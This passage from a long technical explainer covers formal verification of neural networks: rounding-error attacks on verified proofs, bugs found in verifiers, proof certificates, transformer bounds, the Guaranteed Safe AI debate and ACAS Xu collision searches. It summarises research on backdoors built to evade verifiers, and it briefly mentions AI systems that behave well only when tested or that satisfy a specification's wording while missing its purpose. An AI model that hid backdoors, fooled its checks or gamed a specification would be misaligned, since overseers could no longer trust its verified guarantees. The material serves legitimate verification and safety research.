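- *Lean's proof checker.* It is small, and many developers have examined it.
- *The axioms.* Selsam and colleagues assumed standard facts about real numbers, gradients and integrals instead of proving them. One false axiom can make every theorem provable. If x/x = 1 held even for x = 0, then 0 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. Their own early axioms left out some conditions on integrals. Correcting them added conditions to the theorem but did not change the program.
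- *Eigen and the code that connects it to Lean.* The theorem concerns simple matrix operations, and Eigen's fast versions have to give the same results.
- *Arithmetic.* The theorem is about real numbers, while the program computes with rounded ones.
- *The software and hardware that execute the program.* The proof covers the source code and not the instructions that the processor receives.

Verified compilers can remove part of the last item. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a faulty one can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. CakeML is a functional programming language with a compiler proven to preserve the meaning of programs. Œuf is a verified compiler for programs written in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Neither compiles Lean programs, so they do not shrink Certigrad's trusted base, but they show how others could shrink a similar one.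 A verified compiler also does not help if the theorem leaves out something important.

Certigrad's theorem, for instance, does not cover the behaviour of the trained network. Anyone who needs to prove a property of that network has to do so separately, with a tool that has its own trusted base.

### When rounding defeats a proof

A small network shows how a correct proof about real numbers can be false of the running program. It has one input x between 0.5 and 1, and one ReLU node:

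h = max(0, x + 16,777,216)

score of label A = h − 16,777,216

Label B's score is always 0.25. In real arithmetic, A's score equals x, so it is at least 0.5 and the network always chooses A. A verifier can easily prove this.

In single precision, the usual format for running networks, numbers just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) are 2 apart. The computer therefore rounds x + 16,777,216 down to 16,777,216 for every x in the range. A's score becomes 0, so the network always chooses B. In double precision it chooses A again.

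Ordinary networks do not have weights like these, and their rounding errors are far smaller. But a small error can still matter when an input gives two labels almost the same score. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such inputs to networks they had trained normally. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses the optimisation program Gurobi to solve the problem.

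1. They took an image for which MIPVerify had proved robustness and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded.
2. They found the point in the distance ball where the correct label had the smallest lead.
3. They made random changes of about one part in five million to the pixels near that point, until rounding tipped the decision.

They tried this on 64 images, half of them handwritten digits and half from CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that changed the label even though MIPVerify had proved that none existed. A fast algorithm for graphics processors, with larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

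Jia and Rinard chose the brightness of each image to make failure likely, so their result does not mean that a quarter of proofs are false. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) points out this limitation and reports violations of certificates for unaltered test images, though these violations also came from a deliberate search.

One possible remedy is to leave a margin, for example by proving robustness for changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this as a general solution because nobody has shown how large the margin must be. Loose verifiers leave such a margin by accident. CROWN, for example, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so the attack had no false proof to exploit. Jia and Rinard did, however, build a network, choosing its weights themselves, for which CROWN's proof was false.

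Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical errors in the verifier rather than in the network. They hid a backdoor in a network and designed the network's weights so that the optimisation program inside a verifier would miscalculate and miss the backdoor. When Szász and colleagues repeated this attack, MIPVerify and two other optimisation-based tools did not detect the backdoor, but tools based on bound propagation, including β-CROWN and DeepPoly, did.

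Bound propagation does not protect against differences between computers, however. Szász and colleagues built backdoors that react to the precision or order of additions. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly on a graphics processor when it received them ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time. Every verifier they tested detected that backdoor. All of them missed a harder one that also depends on the order of additions, though none of the eight set-ups in the experiment triggered it. They also missed one that depends on precision, and switching from double to single precision triggered it.

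Users can avoid the problem by fixing the precision, the rounding rule and the order of operations, and by having the verifier follow the same order. Fixing the order is hard on graphics processors, where it can vary from run to run. Jia and Rinard suggest using networks whose weights and activations take only a limited set of values, so that the program can round away any error before it builds up.

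### Finding mistakes in verifiers

Verifiers are large programs, so they contain ordinary bugs as well as rounding errors. The verification competition relies on comparisons between tools, which do not reveal every bug. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every property in the competition's vision transformer benchmark. No other tool could contradict these results, but they later turned out to be unsound.

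*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides difficult problems with known answers. The researchers trained small networks on random data to misclassify certain chosen points and resist attack everywhere else. The chosen points are counterexamples, but they lie so close to the boundary between labels that attack algorithms rarely find them. The researchers discarded any that strong attacks found, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. They mixed in problems without planted counterexamples so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

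Several verifiers then ran with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. Any proof of a property that has a hidden counterexample must be wrong.

| Verifier | Problems with a hidden counterexample | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on nodes | 206 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on nodes | 206 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 4 |
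| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

PyRAT answered none of the 186 problems, so its result is less impressive than it looks. Neither PyRAT nor the 2024 version of Marabou supported transformers, which caused 19 of the older Marabou's 29 false proofs.

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. It mishandled average pooling, an operation that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. The library assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning when they did. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the bug, since they shared the faulty code. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how it used Gurobi but did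 not find the exact cause.

The 2026 competition included 60 problems from SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly and received one penalty. It found counterexamples to 45 of the properties, so the counterexamples were no longer well hidden from the best tools. Vibecheck answered 53 correctly with no penalties, while NeuralSAT answered 27 correctly and received eight.

Ladner and colleagues also report totals for the whole regular track. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers penalised:

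| Tool | Correct answers | Penalised answers | Penalised share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |

These figures include missing and invalid counterexamples, such as Agate's, so they are not rates of false proofs. One benchmark on sentence classification accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's penalties and 54 of nnenum's, which suggests that one or two faults caused most of them. However, the organisers may have missed some false proofs.

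### Proof certificates

A proof certificate records the verifier's reasoning in enough detail for a separate, much simpler program to check it. Others can then confirm a proof, as they can confirm a violation by checking the counterexample.

For ReLU networks, the certificate is a tree of cases. Each split on a node creates two branches, and the constraints at the end of each branch are linear. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, then by the Farkas lemma one can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. The verifier only has to record these multipliers at the end of each branch.

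The earlier example of a score s = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) shows how this works. The claim was that s never exceeds 0.6. The output of the second node, b, always satisfies b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5. To prove the claim, the verifier assumes that s > 0.6 and splits on the first node.

| Case | Score | Multipliers in the certificate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First node inactive | s = −2b | 2 for b ≥ 0 | s ≤ 0 |
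| First node active | s = x − 2b | 1 for b ≥ 0 and 1 for b ≥ x − 0.5 | s ≤ 0.5 |

Both results contradict s > 0.6. Finding the right multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that any tightened bounds follow from permitted rules.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof certificates to the verifier Marabou. If rounding has led Marabou to a wrong conclusion in some branch of the proof tree, the certificate check fails at that branch and the user gets a warning. The user can then run a slower, proof-producing solver on that branch and insert its proof into the tree.

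A proof that a property holds can be much longer than a counterexample, because it may have to cover a huge number of cases. If every true property had a short, easily checked proof, NP would equal coNP, which would settle a major open question in computer science. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that large proofs take up a lot of memory, and that the verifier has to switch off any optimisation that the certificate format cannot express. The paper proposes proving the property for a smaller, simplified network and also proving that the simplification is valid.

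Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, shrink proofs by removing facts that the verifier learned during its search but did not need. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time, on top of the time needed to produce the proofs.

Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition. Certificates would be particularly useful for results such as ACT's unconfirmed proofs about vision transformers.

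### Checking the checker

A certificate means that the user has to trust the checker instead of the verifier. Marabou's original checker was part of Marabou, was written in C++ and used rounded arithmetic, so it raised some of the same doubts as the verifier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language and prover, and proved it correct, including its use of the Farkas lemma. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), an early description of the project, describes plans for exact arithmetic and for several modes that trade reliability against speed.

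Exact arithmetic protects against attacks like that of Zombori and colleagues, because a wrong result caused by rounding in the verifier no longer passes the check. But the certificate still describes a network that computes with real numbers, so the check would accept the false conclusion about the network with the 16,777,216 bias.

*PICID* (2025) presents a verifier that writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logical solvers, so that users can choose among existing checkers. The paper reports that the only formally verified checker PICID's developers knew of, the Imandra checker, lacks support for basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks. More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed checking. When a check fails, the user has no certified proof of the property, though the property may still be true.

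An alternative is to prove the verifier correct once, for all inputs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature tool, which is a complex library that runs on several platforms. Researchers have made progress on individual components. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for one component of a verifier called VeRAPAk, using Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. The proof covers every run of that component, whereas a certificate covers one result. However, Dafny relies on the solver Z3 to check the proof, so users must trust both tools as well as the rest of VeRAPAk.

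Exporting a network from the program that runs it to the program that verifies it can also introduce mistakes. *TorchLean* (2026) avoids this step by defining the network once in Lean and using that definition both to run and to verify it. It includes interval bounds and CROWN-style linear bounds on the network's outputs. When these are too loose, an outside solver can search for a better proof, and Lean checks the result. This extends Certigrad's approach from the training program to properties of the network.

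Selsam and colleagues found that writing such proofs substantially increased their overall workload. Language models can now do much of this work. In the workflow of *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), a model turns a published algorithm into code, proposes the intermediate facts that the proof needs, and revises the proof when Dafny rejects it. A person sets the strategy and reviews the statement to be proved. This review is essential because a checker tests only whether the proof is valid, not whether the theorem is the one the user wanted.

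AI systems also write verifiers. Vibecheck's developers, for example, used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to write theirs. Certificates would be stronger evidence than Vibecheck's clean competition record, because a user could rely on each proof without trusting the code that found it.

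## Language models: what can be proved and whether it matters for safety

Language models are transformers, which are networks built around an operation called attention. Even the small vision transformers in the verification competition are hard to verify. Language models are harder because they are far larger and their inputs are words instead of continuous quantities such as brightness.

### Why attention is hard to bound

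A transformer turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer computes three more vectors from it, called a query, a key and a value. To update one word, the layer multiplies the entries of that word's query by the matching entries of each word's key and adds up the products, which gives one score per word. The softmax function turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and the layer uses them as weights to average the values.

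Attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, whereas every multiplication in a ReLU network has a fixed weight as one factor. Suppose a query entry x and a key entry y both lie between 0 and 1. Since x and 1 − y are nonnegative, x(1 − y) ≥ 0, so xy ≤ x. By the same reasoning, xy ≤ y. Which bound is tighter depends on the input. At x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the product is 0.09, and the second bound, 0.1, is tighter than the first, 0.9.

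Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verifier for transformers, which always uses the bound of the form xy ≤ x. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. The smaller of x and y equals x − max(0, x − y), which contains a ReLU, and a line of slope α bounds that ReLU from below. The result is

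xy ≤ (1 − α)x + αy, for any α from 0 to 1.

The BuFFeT tool searches for good values of α, much as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLU nodes. For example, for the expression xy − 0.5x − 0.5y, setting α to 0 or 1 gives an upper bound of 0.5, while setting it to 0.5 gives 0, the true maximum.

The softmax divides one varying quantity by another. If two scores each lie between −1 and 1, each score's proportion lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives a range from 0.07 to 3.69, although no proportion can exceed 1. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds on the softmax, which made it possible to prove more about small attention networks for handwritten digits. The paper leaves tight convex bounds for the products to future work.

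Most transformers also normalise their vectors, which includes dividing by a standard deviation that depends on the input. Liu and colleagues' standard models omit this division, so their proofs apply to a slightly simpler design than the usual one.

Attention lets every word affect every other word in each layer, so a verifier that works backwards from the output has to track many more dependencies. Shi and colleagues reduced this work by computing the bounds for attention layers in a forward pass, and used the tighter backward method elsewhere.

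### Proofs about changed words

A natural robustness property for text is that replacing words with synonyms does not change the model's answer. Verifiers usually prove instead that the answer stays the same when a word's vector moves anywhere within a distance ε. The proof covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within ε of the original word's, and most other points in that region correspond to no word.

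Liu and colleagues tested ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The models had up to six layers and included TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT. For each of 1,400 problems, the team let one word vary and looked for the largest ε they could prove. With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the method of Shi and colleagues. With six layers, it proved values of ε up to 3.6 times as large, because looseness builds up from layer to layer and each improvement has a larger effect in deeper models.

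This is progress in bounding, but when only one word can change, it is easier to answer the original question by testing every version of the sentence. With a vocabulary of 30,000 entries, running the model on all 30,000 versions gives a certain answer. Enumeration is impractical when many words can change at once, since a sentence of 20 words with five synonyms each has 6²⁰ versions, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. Shi and colleagues' method allows several words to vary, but the region then grows and the bounds get looser.

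### How understanding a mechanism shortens a proof

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it carries out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such knowledge to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. This is a much broader kind of claim than local robustness, which concerns only the neighbourhood of one input.

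Their models are tiny transformers with one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters. Each takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and they were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Given 49, 49, 49 and 50, a model puts about 53% of its attention on the 50, which is usually enough for it to output 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

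The most obvious proof ignores all this and runs the model on each of the 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues shortened it in stages:

1. They proved that a model of this design gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. These keep the largest number and the last number and fill the other places with at most one further value. For 12, 30, 50, 20, they include 12, 12, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. The proof then has to consider only combinations of three numbers, in the worst order.
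2. Numbers well below the largest get little attention. The proof can therefore treat them as a group and assume the worst about what the model copies from them, which leaves combinations of two numbers.
3. The attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The proof can replace the full table of scores with this one pattern and bound what is left over.

Each stage replaces some exact calculation with a worst-case assumption, which shortens the proof but loosens the bound. The team measured proof length by counting the arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

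| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

Going from checking all inputs to checking combinations of three numbers is well worth it, since it makes the proof about four million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points. The next step makes the proof another 16 times shorter and loses another 25 points.

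The averaging step in the last two rows shows how much a small piece of knowledge can tighten a bound. Suppose one part of a model contributes −y to a score and another contributes y, give or take 0.1, where y lies between 0 and 10. Bounding the parts separately gives a lower bound of −10.1 on their total. If the proof first moves the second part's average contribution, y, into the first part, the lower bound rises to −0.1.

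Short proofs matter more as the inputs get longer. For models that read 20 numbers, testing every possible input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model. The proof by combinations of three numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

Among proofs of equal length, the bound was tighter for models whose attention scores followed the single pattern more closely. Proofs can therefore be used to test explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose. An explanation that omits something important gives a weak bound, even if it sounds convincing.

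The main obstacle is noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each close to a simple pattern but with small, apparently random deviations. These deviations mostly cancel out in the real model, but a proof that doesn't account for the cancellation has to assume that they combine in the worst way. The resulting error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small. If so, better interpretability would not solve the problem, and they suggest relaxing the worst-case requirement to an estimate of typical behaviour, which could be useful but would no longer be a proof.

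Their task, finding the largest of four numbers, is also unusually easy to specify. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a good answer to a question in English, or of the questions people will ask.

### Circuits with guarantees

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. They usually test a candidate by fixing the activity of everything outside it and checking that the output barely changes on sample inputs. This test can miss inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs.

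In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace sampling with proofs. They join the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs over a whole region of inputs. They can also let the activity outside the circuit take any value that some input in a region would produce, so the result does not depend on one arbitrary choice of fixed values.

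A good circuit should also be small, but smallness is hard to define. Suppose a network combines three parts with "exclusive or", an operation in which two identical parts cancel each other. One part equals the correct output and the other two are copies of an irrelevant input. Removing both copies leaves a correct circuit with a single part, but removing only one spoils the result because nothing cancels the other. A search that removes one part at a time would therefore keep all three. Hadad and colleagues give algorithms for several definitions of smallness, and the stricter definitions require more runs of the verifier.

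In the experiments, even tiny changes to the input broke circuits found by sampling, while the new circuits came with a proof for the whole region. But all the experiments used image networks of the kind that verifiers already handle. The method has to verify the circuit as well as the network, which makes the problem larger, so the limits on size still apply.

### The sizes reached

The table compares these models with GPT-3, which is small enough by current standards to be a cautious comparison.

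| Model | Weights | What researchers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues' transformer | 8,300 | Accuracy over all inputs |
| Vision transformers in the competition | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness around single images, for some images |
| Liu and colleagues' six-layer text model | about 9 million, without the table of word vectors | Robustness when one word's vector moves slightly |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Nothing comparable |

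GPT-3 is nearly 20,000 times as large as the largest of the verified models. Limited memory is one reason larger models are hard to verify. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN normally has to fit the weights and the data for its bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split them between two, and could then compute bounds for a network with about a billion weights using half the memory on each.

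That network had only one hidden layer, however, and depth is the harder problem. Their method that saves the most memory uses interval bounds for some of the inner nodes. In test networks, this shifted the final bounds by about 2.5 with four layers and by about 750 with six. Another of their methods leaves the bounds unchanged but reduces peak memory less. More hardware can therefore make room for a larger network, but the bounds may still be too loose to prove anything about it.

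### A specification, a world model and a verifier

Even a complete proof that synonyms do not change a model's answers would leave open whether the answers are dangerous. Physical harm happens outside the network, so a property of inputs and outputs alone cannot express it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proofs about the effects of an AI system on the world. Their approach needs three components:

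- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings,
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable,
- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

They argue that testing is not enough for very capable systems. Experts tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Test results can also become less reliable as circumstances change. If other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars, for example, the cars' good safety record from earlier years becomes a weaker guide to future safety. A world model can also become outdated, but its assumptions are at least written down, so others can examine them.

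*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) turned the idea into a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Powerful AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and would search for the proof. Instead of deploying these models directly, developers would adapt a model into a network that is easier to verify, and a "gatekeeper" would let that network act only within proven limits. Dalrymple planned to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or allocating mobile phone frequencies.

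The larger aim was to persuade governments and companies to wait. They might agree if they believed that verified systems could bring at least 5% of the value of unrestricted AI and could make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) is the sharpest short criticism. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software testing tool that can also use formal verification. He considers proofs useful but thinks their advocates promise too much. He makes three main points.

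He argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify, and that proofs which treat its rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant. The sizes in the table support his argument about language models. But Dalrymple's plan requires a proof only about the network that acts, not about the largest model. A controller for a power grid could be much smaller.

His second point is that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. His example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence harmless before making it. Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so they cannot write down what "harmless" means. A leading simulation in 2022 followed one very simple cell for only 20 minutes.

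Third, he doubts that verified software could replace general AI. He expects machine learning to outperform such software at many tasks, and a tool that only gives advice becomes an agent once someone writes a short program to carry out the advice.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, names this talk and an essay by Andrew Dickson as the two most substantive critiques. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things, and that the most serious threats involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely. Some of the harms are also hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears in the wrong context, so a specification against misinformation must do more than require every statement to be true.

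Supporters have two main replies. One is that the approach does not promise zero failures. Agustín Martínez Suñé answered Dickson that a specification can refer to probabilities of harm, so the aim is to bound the risk. This corrects an overstatement, but the bound still assumes the world model is right. If a proof limits the risk of an accident to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the 1% matters far more.

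The other reply is that a world model only has to include everything that might happen, not predict what will, just as a verifier's relaxation includes every real behaviour of a network. A proof about a car can allow the driver ahead to brake at any rate that tyres permit, without a theory of why people brake. This is a good answer where physics sets limits, but it is much weaker for systems that talk to people. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader asked how anyone could construct such a model of human psychology. No message is provably safe if the model allows a person to do anything after reading it, so someone would have to justify a limit on what people might do.

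Runtime monitoring is useful even when a guarantee exists, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can detect when the world stops behaving as the model allows. The objection, raised in the same discussion, that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless is therefore mistaken.

The dispute is therefore partly about which systems matter most. Engineers already have usable models of electricity grids, and a proven bound there could be valuable. Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson mainly address claims about general-purpose AI, for which the replies contain no world model and no specification for most of what such systems do.

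### The programme in 2026

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme had dropped the part that would have trained verifiable AI systems. Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI models had improved faster than expected, so a separate team to develop the necessary abilities seemed much less valuable. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

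Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reported in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the £18 million set aside for this work had gone to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. She also judged that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

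One early target is a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and similar sites. In an earlier American programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by experts, including attacks on a helicopter with a crew. ARIA hopes that AI will make the proofs for such software faster and cheaper to produce.

ARIA gave the speed of AI progress and the political outlook as its reasons for the change, and did not present it as a concession to its critics. Still, the new starting point avoids most of their objections, because a firewall is ordinary code with exact rules and its specification concerns data packets instead of human welfare. Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk that he broadly supports using AI to write verified software. The original claim, that it is possible to obtain a useful guarantee about a learned system's effects on the physical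 world, remains untested. Ammann still lists verified controllers for energy, transport and medical devices among the later goals. She also expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will need to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions, which the critics consider the hardest parts.

### Whether developers should see the specifications

Critch and Krueger would withhold some specifications from developers, because developers who know a specification may build a system that satisfies its text but misses its purpose. They compare this to testing an image classifier on images it was not trained on. If a system also meets specifications its designers have not seen, that is evidence about the system and the quality of the design process.

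The comparison is not exact, because a classifier can memorise its training images, but a system cannot pass verification by memorising examples when the proof covers every case in the specification. It can still exploit differences between the specification and what people wanted. For example, an AI system could provably obey a specification that forbids it to output any DNA sequence on a list of known pathogens, yet output a slightly altered sequence that is just as dangerous. A withheld specification that covered altered sequences could reveal this.

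The argument matters more when AI systems learn from a proof checker. ARIA hopes that AI companies will use its tools in training, because a checker that requires a proof for all cases is harder to cheat than a set of tests. This is true of the proof itself, but training would also reward any system that found a gap in the specification, because the checker would accept the result.

Withholding specifications conflicts with Dalrymple and colleagues' wish for certificates that others can audit and for risk limits that the public helps to set. A secret specification also becomes less useful with repeated testing, because developers who learn that their system failed, change it and try again gradually fit the system to the hidden requirement, much as researchers in certified training tuned their settings to the test images.

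Hidden specifications also create a technical difficulty, because verifiers succeed most easily on networks whose developers trained them with the property being checked in mind. A network designed around the published specifications may be impossible to verify against a hidden one, even one it satisfies. The verifier would then return "unknown", and the evaluators would have to fall back on testing.

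## Collision-avoidance networks in flight: from single decisions to whole encounters

Harm and surroundings are easier to describe for the ACAS Xu networks than for a language model. The harm is a collision, and a basic model of the surroundings needs only the positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft. But the proofs by Katz and colleagues did not establish whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice, second after second, stays clear of the other aircraft.

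In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions across the full range of speeds and angles covered in their training, but found cases where the aircraft collide.

### A favourable model of flight

In flight, one of the 45 networks issues an advisory every second, and the resulting turn changes the inputs for the next advisory.

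Bak and Tran modelled this loop under assumptions that favour the system:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The guided aircraft follows each advisory at once and turns at exactly the advised rate. If the advisory is "clear of conflict", it flies straight on.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed.
- The intruder flies in a straight line.

The model leaves out the noisy sensors, slow reactions and turning intruders of real encounters. A proof of safety in the model may therefore not hold in real flight, but a collision found in it is stronger evidence of danger, because bad sensors or a slow pilot cannot have caused it.

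An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, just outside the system's range. It ends in a near mid-air collision, called a collision here, if they come within 500 feet horizontally when no vertical separation is left. The guided aircraft flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. In some encounters both aircraft stay at the same altitude, and in others the vertical gap closes steadily.

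### Rounding the state and searching backwards

It would take an enormous amount of computation to bound the outputs of 45 networks over every possible encounter, when the network in use can change every second. Bak and Tran avoided this by changing the system slightly, so that it rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before a network runs. Their first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The rounding affects only the networks' inputs, and the aircraft still move continuously.

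The networks now have a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run them on every input instead of computing bounds for each layer. This works for networks of any size or type, as long as the state has few variables.

The program searches backwards from the collisions because they occupy a circle only 1,000 feet across, while an encounter can start in far more places.

1. It divides all collisions into cells. It puts the intruder at the centre of the map, flying east, since only relative positions and headings matter. Each cell covers a small range of positions, headings and speeds. It also fixes the last advisory and whether the vertical gap was closing. The first attempt had 1,267,200 cells.
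2. For each cell, it computes exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. It runs the networks on every grid point in this earlier region and keeps only the parts where a network would have given that advisory. Five networks are possible at each point, one for each advisory that might have come before.
4. If a remaining part lies beyond 60,760 feet, the program has found a path from a normal start to a collision. Otherwise it repeats steps 2 and 3 from each remaining part.

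Bak and Tran proved that if every trail ends inside the system's range, the rounded system has no collisions. They also proved that if the program refines the grid each time it finds a collision that the original networks would have avoided, it must eventually either prove the rounded system safe or find a collision in the original system. The original system may still be unsafe even if the rounded one is safe.

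### Collisions in under a minute

For the full range of speeds, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding, and the aircraft collided again.

In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft guided by the system. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the two still collide. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the turn can start earlier, or adding a "do not turn" advisory. The range may not be the main problem, because the aircraft seems to have enough time to turn. Flying at 100 feet per second straight towards an intruder, it needs about 14 seconds of strong turning to get 500 feet off the intruder's line. Even at the highest closing speed, it has more than 45 seconds between the intruder coming within range and the two meeting.

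They found another case more worrying. A fast intruder is catching up with the guided aircraft, which is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight. But the system advises a turn back into the intruder's path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the advice.

Engineers often judge such systems by comparing the number of collisions with and without the system in many simulations. A system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one scores well, so a good score can hide failures like the tail chase.

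### What the 32-minute proof covers

Many of the collisions involved a slow guided aircraft, so Bak and Tran repeated the search with its speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They also halved the grid's steps for position and speed. The new search found no collisions. It checked 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors, and the slowest cell took 63 seconds.

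This proves only the rounded system safe. An original network can give different advice elsewhere in a grid cell than at its centre, and one different turn can change the rest of the encounter. The proof would cover the software on an aircraft only if that software did the same rounding. Bak and Tran suggest this as a route to certification, since rounding usually makes a controller only slightly worse. A rounded system behaves like a large lookup table, which the networks were meant to replace, but nobody has to store the table because the networks compute each entry when needed.

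The proof has two other limits. It checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, so in principle they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. The speed range is also unusual, because 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise.

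The safe range does not extend much lower. In the range from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the search found a collision in the original system, with the guided aircraft flying at 964.1 feet per second. The encounter began 75 seconds before the two aircraft lost vertical separation. The rounded system was safe in this range too when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude.

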